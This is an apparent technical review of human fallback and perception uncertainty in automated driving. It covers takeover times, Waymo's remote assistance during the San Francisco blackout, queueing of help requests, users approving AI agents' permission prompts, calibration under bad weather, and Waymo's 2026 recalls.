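The usual measure is *takeover time*, which runs from the request to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies. These averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles.

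Much of this range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. In one study, drivers only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, a countdown gave them 60 seconds, and they took 19.8. A 2017 review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found the same pattern across the most common time limits:

| Time available | Average takeover time |
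|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so takeover time partly measures how urgent the situation seems. A fast takeover is not necessarily a good one, since a driver who reacts in 1.14 seconds has hardly had time to check a mirror. Liang and colleagues report that tight time limits lead to overreactions and poorer driving.

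Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found the largest delays for tasks that occupy the eyes, mind and hands together, such as typing a message. Tasks that occupy only the eyes and mind had a smaller effect. Drivers respond faster to a request with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one. Age has no consistent effect.

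Distraction also affects how well people drive afterwards. An earlier review of eleven studies concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully, and many experiments have since used 7 seconds as a standard. But Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still understand the situation poorly after that time, and that most may need longer in real traffic.

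People who had already been through one takeover in an experiment responded faster the next time. Drivers whose cars rarely hand over control will not get that practice, so experiments with repeated takeovers may overestimate how quickly they would respond.

Takeover times are skewed, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that individual drivers may take much longer than the mean, and that crashes come from these outliers. The ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157 are almost four times the average of 2.72 seconds, but that average doesn't show how many drivers would need more than ten.

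*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* points out that most of the evidence comes from simulators. Results from real cars can differ substantially. Liang and colleagues calculated that 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers took an average of only 1.14 seconds.

### Hands on the wheel and understanding of the scene

Researchers also disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some measure until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition because the time to put hands on the wheel hardly changes between situations. They suggest that this movement is largely a reflex, and so is weak evidence that the driver is ready.

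Neither definition requires the driver to understand the traffic. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* cites an experiment in which Lu and colleagues showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions of the other cars. People needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this, and at least 20 seconds to judge the cars' relative speeds. Other studies found that drivers took about 8 seconds to notice hidden or developing hazards, and about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over.

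At 100 km/h, a car travels 76 metres in the average takeover time and more than 550 metres in 20 seconds. Over much of that distance, the driver may be steering without knowing how fast the car behind is approaching.

The best warning time depends on the goal. In experiments cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice and most safely with 7, but understood the situation best with 16 to 30. More time does not always help, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the individual driver will need and add a buffer. In studies that recommended a time limit, the buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time.

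Long notice is hard to give when the problem is perception. A gate can warn drivers 16 seconds ahead only if it reacts to weak, early evidence, which causes more false alarms, and drivers learn to ignore them. If it waits for strong evidence, the warning may come too late for anyone to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes tests of two real vehicles in situations that made them leave their lane. The vehicles requested a takeover about half a second before they crossed the line, which is less than a fifth of the average takeover time.

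### Remote assistants

Unlike a driver, who has been sitting in the car, a remote assistant first sees the scene when the request arrives. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). Assistants answer requests from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars, and the car can reject their advice.

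Whether 70 assistants are enough depends on how many requests the cars make. If each car made one request an hour and each request took a minute to answer, 3,000 cars would keep 50 assistants busy. At two requests an hour, they would need 100. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars make requests, and none disclosed it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). In its reply, Waymo argues that the raw number means little because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers.

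The reply also gives the average time between request and answer as "a matter of seconds". That may be long enough to confirm that a traffic light is dark. But if people need 20 seconds to judge relative speeds, an assistant who answers in five seconds has to leave that judgement to the car.

This division of labour can fail. The senator's office cites a federal investigation of a case in which an assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car could have rejected the advice but followed it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that the relevant question is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together.

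The senator's report also criticises Waymo for using assistants in the Philippines, where about half of them work. The median one-way transmission delay is 250 milliseconds there and 150 milliseconds in the United States. That difference could matter in remote driving, but it is tiny compared with the time a person needs to understand a scene, or with the delays that mattered in San Francisco, which lasted minutes.

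### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, however, a car uses an uncertainty-gated fallback to a person. It sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it should proceed, and waits at the junction for the answer.

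This timeline combines a filing by Waymo (2026) to California's transport regulator with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on the records of the city's emergency services:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
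| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
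| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about automated vehicles |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stoppages, an average of almost two per vehicle. The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, wrongly counting each stoppage as a separate vehicle.

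Waymo says the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, and that the company cannot always tell whether a car needed help. More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. That is over four for every stoppage, so the driving software could usually handle a dark junction.

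The harm depended on where the cars stopped and for how long, and Waymo has kept those details confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that in January the company had even declined to give regulators the number of stoppages in public, citing trade secrets. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The city considers these numbers too low because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

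Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's own roadside teams or tow trucks had retrieved 62 vehicles.

Police, firefighters and dispatchers reach Waymo through a separate telephone line. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. This second queue made the first one worse, because the people who could have told Waymo which cars to move first were also waiting. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the mayor eventually had to contact the company's executives himself.

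### A queue with a shared cause

Such a backlog can build up quickly. In an invented example, a company has ten remote assistants, and each request takes one of them a minute. Together they can answer 10 requests a minute, so a normal demand of 5 a minute keeps half of them busy. Then a power cut raises demand to 20 a minute, and the queue grows by 10 cars every minute. After 30 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another 30 minutes for an answer.

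If demand then returns to 5 cars a minute, the assistants still need an hour to clear the queue, because it shrinks by only 5 cars a minute.

Staffing for the average works only while cars ask for unrelated reasons, because one car's request then makes another's no more likely. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason at the same time. The next table shows how the longest queue in the first 30 minutes would change under different assumptions:

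| Assumption | Longest queue |
|---|---|
| Ten assistants | 300 cars |
| Fifteen assistants | 150 cars |
| Twenty assistants | No lasting queue |
| Ten assistants, but the company cuts demand back to 5 a minute after 5 minutes | 50 cars |
| Ten assistants, and every 20 waiting cars cause one more request a minute | About 700 cars |

Early detection helps more here than a 50% increase in staff. In the last row, cars block other cars, which then also need help. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of the blackout and speculated that poor sorting of requests could have made delays spiral. With 300 cars in the queue, a car that blocks an ambulance waits half an hour if assistants answer requests in order of arrival, but about a minute if they take it first.

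The queue also affects when a car should request help. Suppose a wrong decision at a dark junction is as bad as 100,000 minutes of delay, and assistants never make mistakes. Under Chow's rule, a car that would wait one minute should request help if its chance of error exceeds 0.001%. If the wait is 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 0.03%. A gate with a fixed threshold does not adjust for the wait, so it keeps sending requests that nobody can answer in time. Even a threshold adjusted for the car's own wait would produce too many requests, because each request also delays the cars behind it in the queue.

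### Waymo's changes and the critics

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert that reacts to a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and it can also mark a region as blacked out. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company's director of product management told city supervisors at a March 2026 hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact an assistant at a dark signal.

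In the invented example, these changes correspond to cutting demand after five minutes. They also remove a human check in the conditions where the cars used it most. Little is lost if assistants almost always told the cars to proceed, since the checks were then mostly false alarms, but the changes will cause missed triggers if assistants sometimes spotted a danger. Waymo's filing does not state how often assistants advised a car to wait, so outsiders cannot tell which is true.

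Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed assistants and lost communications. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, sees the outage as a reason to regulate remote operation.

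The city wants regulators to require joint exercises, disclosure of where and how long cars stop, and emergency plans that grow with fleet size. An earthquake could knock out far more traffic signals than the substation fire did and also cut the wireless connection to the assistants.

At the hearing, Waymo apologised for its poor communication with the city and said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but gave no numbers. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 53-minute call with a California law that, from July 2026, requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The law does not cover the cars' own requests.

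Marking a blackout also doesn't help when something else affects many cars at once. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Other companies use a different default when a request goes unanswered. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A car in the middle of a city junction often has no equally simple option.

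### People who supervise agents

A person who approves an agent's command also has to judge a situation at short notice, often after dozens of steps they have not followed. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. This could mean that nearly all the commands are harmless, or that users have stopped reading them.

The approval rate alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If 5 of every 100 commands are wrong, a user who judges every command correctly approves 95% of them, and a user who never reads them approves 100%. A company could measure attention directly by inserting harmless test commands that users should reject, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners inspect.

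The evidence on agents is most limited here. In a takeover experiment, researchers choose the hazard and know what a good response looks like, so they can count bad responses. An approval log records that the user clicked, but not whether they understood the command or should have refused it. The 93% figure also comes from a single product, used mainly by programmers.

Research on computer security warnings provides indirect evidence of *habituation*, the weakening of a response to something repeated. In a three-week field experiment published in 2018, Vance and colleagues repeatedly showed people permission warnings on their phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. But people do not ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections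 but less than a quarter of those about malware and phishing.

Habituation could make asking a question worse than not asking. In the earlier database example, the company loses an average of 45 minutes when the agent acts alone and only 2 when it asks a careful employee. But an employee who picks one of the two records without looking is wrong half the time. Each wrong deletion takes 100 minutes to repair, so the average loss from asking rises to 2 + 50 = 52 minutes. The company would then lose less time by letting the agent guess, though it would be better to remove enough needless questions that the employee starts reading them again.

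One way to reduce the number of permission prompts is to limit what an agent can damage. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network, reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Users can then focus on commands that reach beyond the sandbox.

Experiments on how well people answer when many agents ask at once are scarce. Older research on robots offers a rough upper limit. If a robot can work alone for a time A and then needs a person's attention for a time Q, Olsen and Goodrich's *fan-out* formula from 2003 gives the number of robots one person can supervise as

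N = (A + Q) / Q

If each agent works for 18 minutes between questions and each question needs 2 minutes of attention, one supervisor can handle N = 10 agents. If the supervisor needs 2 more minutes to recall what the agent was doing, Q doubles and N falls to 5.5. The time needed to regain an understanding of the task therefore matters for supervisors of agents, as it does for drivers. A supervisor under pressure can keep up with ten agents by skipping this step, but then answers without the context.

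The formula also assumes that questions arrive one after another. If the customer database fails, all ten agents may ask about it at once, and if each answer takes 4 minutes, the last agent waits 40 minutes. The harness could detect the shared cause and ask the supervisor once, much as Waymo can now mark a blackout for its whole fleet. This would shorten the wait to 4 minutes, but a wrong answer would affect all ten tasks.

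## How well perception uncertainty holds up in unfamiliar driving conditions

A gate can stop the car or call a person only if its uncertainty estimate rises when something is wrong. Developers calibrate the estimate and choose its threshold using data they already have. The estimate faces a harder test when the car encounters weather, a city or an object that is not in those data.

An uncertainty estimate can hold up in one respect and fail in another. Suppose fog lowers a detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 for every box, and 60% of the boxes are correct. Uncertainty has risen by the right amount, but a gate cannot use it to separate the wrong boxes from the correct ones. Another estimator might rank the boxes perfectly, but only once the obstacle is too close for the car to brake in time. There are therefore three separate questions: whether uncertainty rises under a shift, whether it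 rises on the wrong outputs, and whether it rises early enough. Researchers have studied the first two far more than the third.

### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made an early large comparison of uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. They trained networks on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes), and applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, to the test photographs at five intensities each. The corruptions didn't change the correct labels, so they could compare confidence with accuracy at every intensity.

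One of the methods was *temperature scaling*, a common way to recalibrate a finished network. It divides the raw outputs z by a constant T before applying the softmax function:

p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Developers choose the temperature T, which divides the network's raw outputs, so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled data not used for training. Suppose a network has two classes and its raw outputs for an image differ by 2. Without scaling, its confidence is 0.88. If predictions like this are right only 73% of the time, T = 2 lowers the confidence to 0.73. If fog then cuts their accuracy to 60%, the confidence stays at 0.73 because T is fixed, although T would need to be about 4.9 to match the new accuracy.

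Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the corruption grew. The methods had similarly low calibration errors at low intensities. At high intensities, temperature scaling's error rose significantly, though it still did better than the unscaled network. An ensemble of ten networks was the most accurate and the best calibrated, and five networks were enough for most of the gain. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

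Ovadia and colleagues also tested images that belonged to none of the training classes. Most methods gave confident answers when networks trained on handwritten digits received letters. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 received images of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of all the methods. This does not necessarily show that temperature scaling distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones, because a temperature above 1 lowers confidence on both.

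### Whether uncertainty rises by the right amount

Unlike a classifier, which chooses one label for an image, a driving detector first has to find the objects. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares the calibration of several detectors in clear weather and in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The detectors from the YOLO family had an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.03 in every condition. The ECE of Faster R-CNN, an older design, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. Another detector's ECE rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night.

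In these results, the choice of detector mattered more than the weather. Rain added 0.08 to Faster R-CNN's calibration error, but its error in clear weather was already at least 0.17 higher than YOLO's. A designer who replaced one detector with another therefore could not keep the same gate threshold. ECE also measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction. The direction matters because an underconfident detector causes needless stops in the rain, while an overconfident one causes missed triggers.

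The low figures for YOLO need care because ECE depends on which boxes it counts. Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes in fog. Of these, 950 have a score of 0.01 and are all wrong, and 50 have a score of 0.80 but only half of them are right. The ECE is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.025

A detector's expected calibration error (ECE) can look excellent across all its boxes even when the boxes that the planner would use are badly overconfident. In one example, deleting all boxes that score below 0.5 leaves 50 boxes with an ECE of 0.30. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reviews work by Kuzucu and colleagues, who found that common test protocols measure accuracy and calibration on different sets of boxes. They measured both on the boxes that a deployed system would keep. On street photographs with artificial fog, recalibration improved the detector's confidence scores, but the fog still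 made it place boxes less accurately. Recalibration also can't help with objects that the detector misses, because they have no score to adjust.

A recalibration fitted in familiar conditions can fail in new ones, as the fixed temperature T does. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) describes this problem in 3D object detectors and proposes a correction that accounts for how densely the known data cover an input. On nuScenes, the method gave better uncertainty estimates than the methods it was compared with, in both familiar and shifted conditions. This adaptive correction is the obvious remedy for a fixed temperature, but it relies on the network representing unfamiliar objects differently from familiar ones.

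Trajectory prediction adds further uncertainty, because a car can recognise a pedestrian correctly and still be wrong about where the person will walk. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, notes that many prediction models assume that the training data match the conditions of use, which is rarely true. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) tests how much this matters for pedestrians. The predictor outputs a most likely path and a region around it that should contain the true position with a stated probability. The calibration error measures how far the share of true positions that fall inside the regions differs from that probability.

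The researchers trained one version of the predictor with data from the ETH pedestrian dataset and another with three other datasets, then tested both on ETH. They repeated this with a training objective of their own, meant to improve calibration:

| Training objective | Training data | Average position error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ETH | 1.14 m | 0.157 |
| Standard | Three other datasets | 0.93 m | 0.274 |
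| New | ETH | 3.25 m | 0.060 |
| New | Three other datasets | 1.01 m | 0.183 |

With the standard objective, the predictor trained elsewhere was 18% more accurate, probably because it had more training data, but its calibration error was 75% higher. A company that checked only position error after entering a new city would miss this problem. The new objective reduced calibration error in both cases, but the error still tripled under the shift. Its best-calibrated version had an average position error of more than 3 metres. Uncertainty regions wide enough to reflect these errors would leave a car little room to pass anyone.

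Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested a traffic predictor across different locations in nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*. They combined a model designed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty with prior knowledge expressed as rules, and report substantially better calibration than earlier methods. That is progress on prediction in new cities, but the predictor could still be less reliable there than in the city where it was trained.

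### Whether it rises on the errors

Most driving tests of this question use *semantic segmentation*, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, and the mIoU is the average over all classes.

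*Semantic Prism* (2026) reports one of the harder tests. The networks had learned from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in clear weather, and the researchers applied them without any adjustment to 406 real photographs of fog, night, rain and snow from a dataset called ACDC. The AUROC measures how well the uncertainty ranks wrong pixels above correct ones:

| Network and uncertainty score | mIoU | ECE | AUROC |
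|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | 46.5% | 10.6% | 0.841 |
| DDPS-B0 | 48.4% | 12.1% | 0.816 |
| Semantic Prism, highest class score | 46.9% | 8.5% | 0.890 |
| Semantic Prism, its own risk score | 46.9% | 8.5% | 0.908 |

Even the weakest of these estimators ranks errors far better than chance in weather that its network never saw in training. DDPS-B0 is the most accurate of the three networks but has the worst uncertainty estimates, so a designer cannot choose a network for a gate by its accuracy. The last two rows use identical predictions and differ only in how the uncertainty is computed from the network's output. The better method raised the AUROC slightly and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.66 to 0.76. The second measure is more sensitive to false alarms when errors are rare.

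A gate has to find dangerous errors, but an average over pixels gives them little weight. In a 1,024 by 512 pixel image, a distant pedestrian measuring 10 by 25 pixels covers about 0.05% of the area. A network could confidently label the whole person as road and the AUROC would hardly change. Many easily found errors lie along the blurred outlines of buildings and trees, which have little bearing on the car's decisions. The examples from *Semantic Prism* include some confident errors with low risk scores. *DA-Cal* (2026), a paper on recalibrating such networks for new conditions, gives rare classes equal weight in its calibration measures for a related reason.

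*Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows most directly that calibration and error detection can change independently. It compares an ordinary network with UniMatchV2, which also learns from unlabelled images, on Cityscapes photographs with increasing amounts of artificial fog and rain. As the fog thickened, calibration deteriorated, but the networks' uncertainty estimates identified errors about as well as before. In rain, calibration was fairly stable and error detection improved.

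UniMatchV2 was more accurate than the ordinary network. In one rainy picture, it recognised a bus that the ordinary network got wrong, but the ordinary network was very uncertain about its mistake, while UniMatchV2 was less uncertain. In another picture, the ordinary network was highly uncertain about an error to which UniMatchV2 gave low uncertainty. In a car that falls back when uncertainty is high, the less accurate network could have been safer in that second scene. Two pictures are too few to show how common this is.

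The best estimator also depends on the weather. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested two methods that average several outputs. *Test-time augmentation* runs one network on altered copies of the same image, and a *deep sub-ensemble* adds several separately trained final parts to a mostly shared network. Test-time augmentation had the best calibration in artificial rain, but its calibration was notably worse in artificial fog, where the sub-ensemble was the best at marking errors.

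These two studies of artificial weather measure the share of wrong pixels that the network marks as uncertain. This share can rise simply because the network marks more pixels as uncertain overall, including correct ones. Suppose an estimator marks 60% of the wrong pixels and 10% of the correct ones in clear weather. In rain, it marks 70% and 50%. The measure has risen by 10 percentage points, but the false alarm rate is five times as high, and a gate that triggered this often would soon be useless.

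Evidence on whole objects is less encouraging than the pixel results. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor for predicting missed people lost most of its benefit in images of rain, snow and fog. Chen and colleagues' simulated car also failed to flag about 40% of objects of kinds not used to set its threshold.

### Whether it rises in time

A test on separate photographs cannot show whether uncertainty rises early enough for the car to fall back, because it doesn't track how uncertainty changes over time. A proper test would replay the minutes before a detector fails, note when the uncertainty crosses the threshold, and compare the time left before the failure with the time the car needs to complete the fallback.

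Suppose a car is driving at 100 km/h in fog so thick that its detector first picks up a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead. The detector immediately and correctly marks the shape as uncertain. To stop before reaching the lorry, the car would have to brake at 6.4 m/s², which is above the 5 m/s² threshold for an emergency manoeuvre in UN Regulation No. 157. At a moderate 4 m/s², it could stop within 60 metres only from 79 km/h or less. The uncertainty signal was correct but came too late. The car should have slowed down when the fog reduced the detector's range, before any object was detected.

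Monitors that assess the whole scene can warn earlier than monitors that assess single objects, but they are less specific. A car that slows down for every patch of mist will often slow down unnecessarily. Aher's camera monitor warned before the detector failed, but its lead was measured on a scale of artificial severity, which can't be converted into seconds.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole chain. The study simulated cars following other vehicles in rain and fog, with a controller that brakes according to what the camera software reports. Before the drive, the researchers used simulated data to train a network that takes a report, such as a distance of 40 metres to the car ahead, and returns the set of true situations that could have produced it. During the drive, the car acts on the most dangerous situation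 in that set. For example, if the true distance could be anything from 25 to 45 metres, the car brakes as if it were 25.

The correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios (73%) in which the original software had led to a safety violation, and it made the trips only 2.8% longer on average. In those 33 scenarios, the uncertainty estimate was good enough and came early enough to keep the car safe. The method failed in the other 12, where the set computed in advance did not always contain the true situation. It also needs experts to name the conditions that matter, such as rain and fog, so the simulation does not test conditions they did not list.

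### Artificial and real bad weather

Artificial weather lets researchers compare the same street with and without fog, so any change in the result must come from the fog. Cityscapes and ACDC show different streets as well as different weather, so researchers comparing results on the two can't tell exactly how much each difference contributed.

Testing a monitor on artificially corrupted images can make it look better than it is. A fog simulator typically makes each pixel paler according to its distance, and a monitor can learn this regular pattern, especially if its developers trained it with the same simulator. Real fog is uneven and comes with wet asphalt, reflected headlights and drops on the lens, which a filter over a sunny photograph does not add. The filter also misses changes in how people behave in wet weather, such as carrying umbrellas, walking faster and crossing where they can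 avoid puddles.

Simulators usually apply one problem at a time and increase its severity in equal steps. On real roads, problems can occur together, such as low sun on a wet road beside a line of cones. A monitor that scores glare and rain separately may not have been exposed to both at once.

The AUROC of 0.91 on ACDC is therefore stronger evidence than a similar score in artificial fog, because ACDC uses real photographs. But real datasets have their own bias. People have to label each picture, and worse weather makes the correct label harder to determine, so the most dangerous pictures are the hardest to include. ACDC also covers only four conditions, all of which concern visibility. It cannot test scenes that the camera captures clearly but the software misinterprets, which seems to have been the problem in several of the failures on American roads in 2026.

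### The 2026 recalls

Waymo recalled its driving software four times between May and November 2026 because its cars drove on when they should have stopped, stayed stopped or kept out. US law requires the company to describe each defect in a filing to NHTSA, and two of these filings contain a fairly detailed chronology.

In the first incident, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit on 20 April. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The failure was therefore in the response, because in terms of a graded gate, the car used the mild fallback when it needed the severe one. As an interim measure, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of floods, so part of the decision no longer depended on the car's perception.

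The second filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and concerns how they drive in freeway construction zones. Six cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The filing attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

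The remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it detects that it "may be" in a construction zone. Slowing down in this way is effectively an uncertainty-gated fallback. All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites a later filing that lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass a rolling road block. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) explains that police create these by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody overtakes.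 There are no signs for them, so a driver unfamiliar with them has to work out what the police want.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it may return. The company soon suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country too.

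On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall for closed freeway lanes had no final remedy yet, and Waymo reported no related collisions or injuries. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

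The descriptions point to different parts of the chain:

| Situation | What the car did | Part that failed, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April | Detected the water, slowed, drove on | Response |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April | Drove past the closure signs | Recognition |
| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area, May | Drove between the cones | Priorities, recognition or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November | Entered the lanes and kept driving | Not specified |
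| Officer directing traffic | Followed the directions until it lost sight of the officer | Handling of an interrupted signal |

Judged by outcome, these were missed triggers, because the cars needed to act more cautiously and did not. They do not show that the uncertainty estimates were wrong, because Waymo has not published what its software computed in the seconds before. When a car drove past a closure sign, the software may have estimated almost no uncertainty. It may also have estimated high uncertainty that still fell below the gate's threshold, or the planner may have rated braking on a freeway as more dangerous than continuing. Each explanation calls for a different repair. In its Tesla investigation, NHTSA asked about confidence scores and the time needed to recognise an obstruction, and Waymo's answers to the same questions could settle much of this.

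The filings also omit the number of closures the cars handled correctly. Eleven incidents in six weeks could mean one incident per hundred closures or one per hundred thousand. Without that number, it is also impossible to tell whether the June update reduced the rate.

The 13 construction-zone events of the spring happened on only three days, which is evidence that failures cluster. Cars with the same software, sent past the same signs, tend to make the same mistake, much as the members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong class, so a second Waymo car following the first is not an independent check. Each series ended when the company's safety committee restricted freeway driving. The committee began reviewing the Phoenix events the day after five of them occurred, and it met about the Bay Area events the day after they occurred.

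### How far to rely on the estimates

The case for relying on perception uncertainty is strongest in poor visibility. On real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night, three networks without retraining ranked wrong pixels as more uncertain than correct ones 82% to 91% of the time. Ensembles lose calibration more slowly than a single network, and five members provide most of the benefit. A gate also works with an inexact probability, as long as it falls on the right side of the threshold, and many false alarms are tolerable if the first response is mild. Miao and colleagues' cars avoided almost three-quarters of the violations with a delay of less than 3%. Waymo's overall record also gives some support. Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, though nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of that reduction comes from its gates.

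The case against relying on these estimates is that they are least tested in the situations where a car most needs them. None of the shift tests above contains a closed ramp, an officer's gesture or a rolling road block. A camera can capture all of these clearly, so an image-quality monitor would not flag them, and a detector that misses the meaning of a row of cones produces no output for it that could receive a low score. Even a rule to slow down when the car may be in a construction zone works only if the software detects that possibility. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written before the autumn incidents, Koopman doubts the way the company validates its rapid repairs. NHTSA is also examining why Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after an update meant to prevent it.

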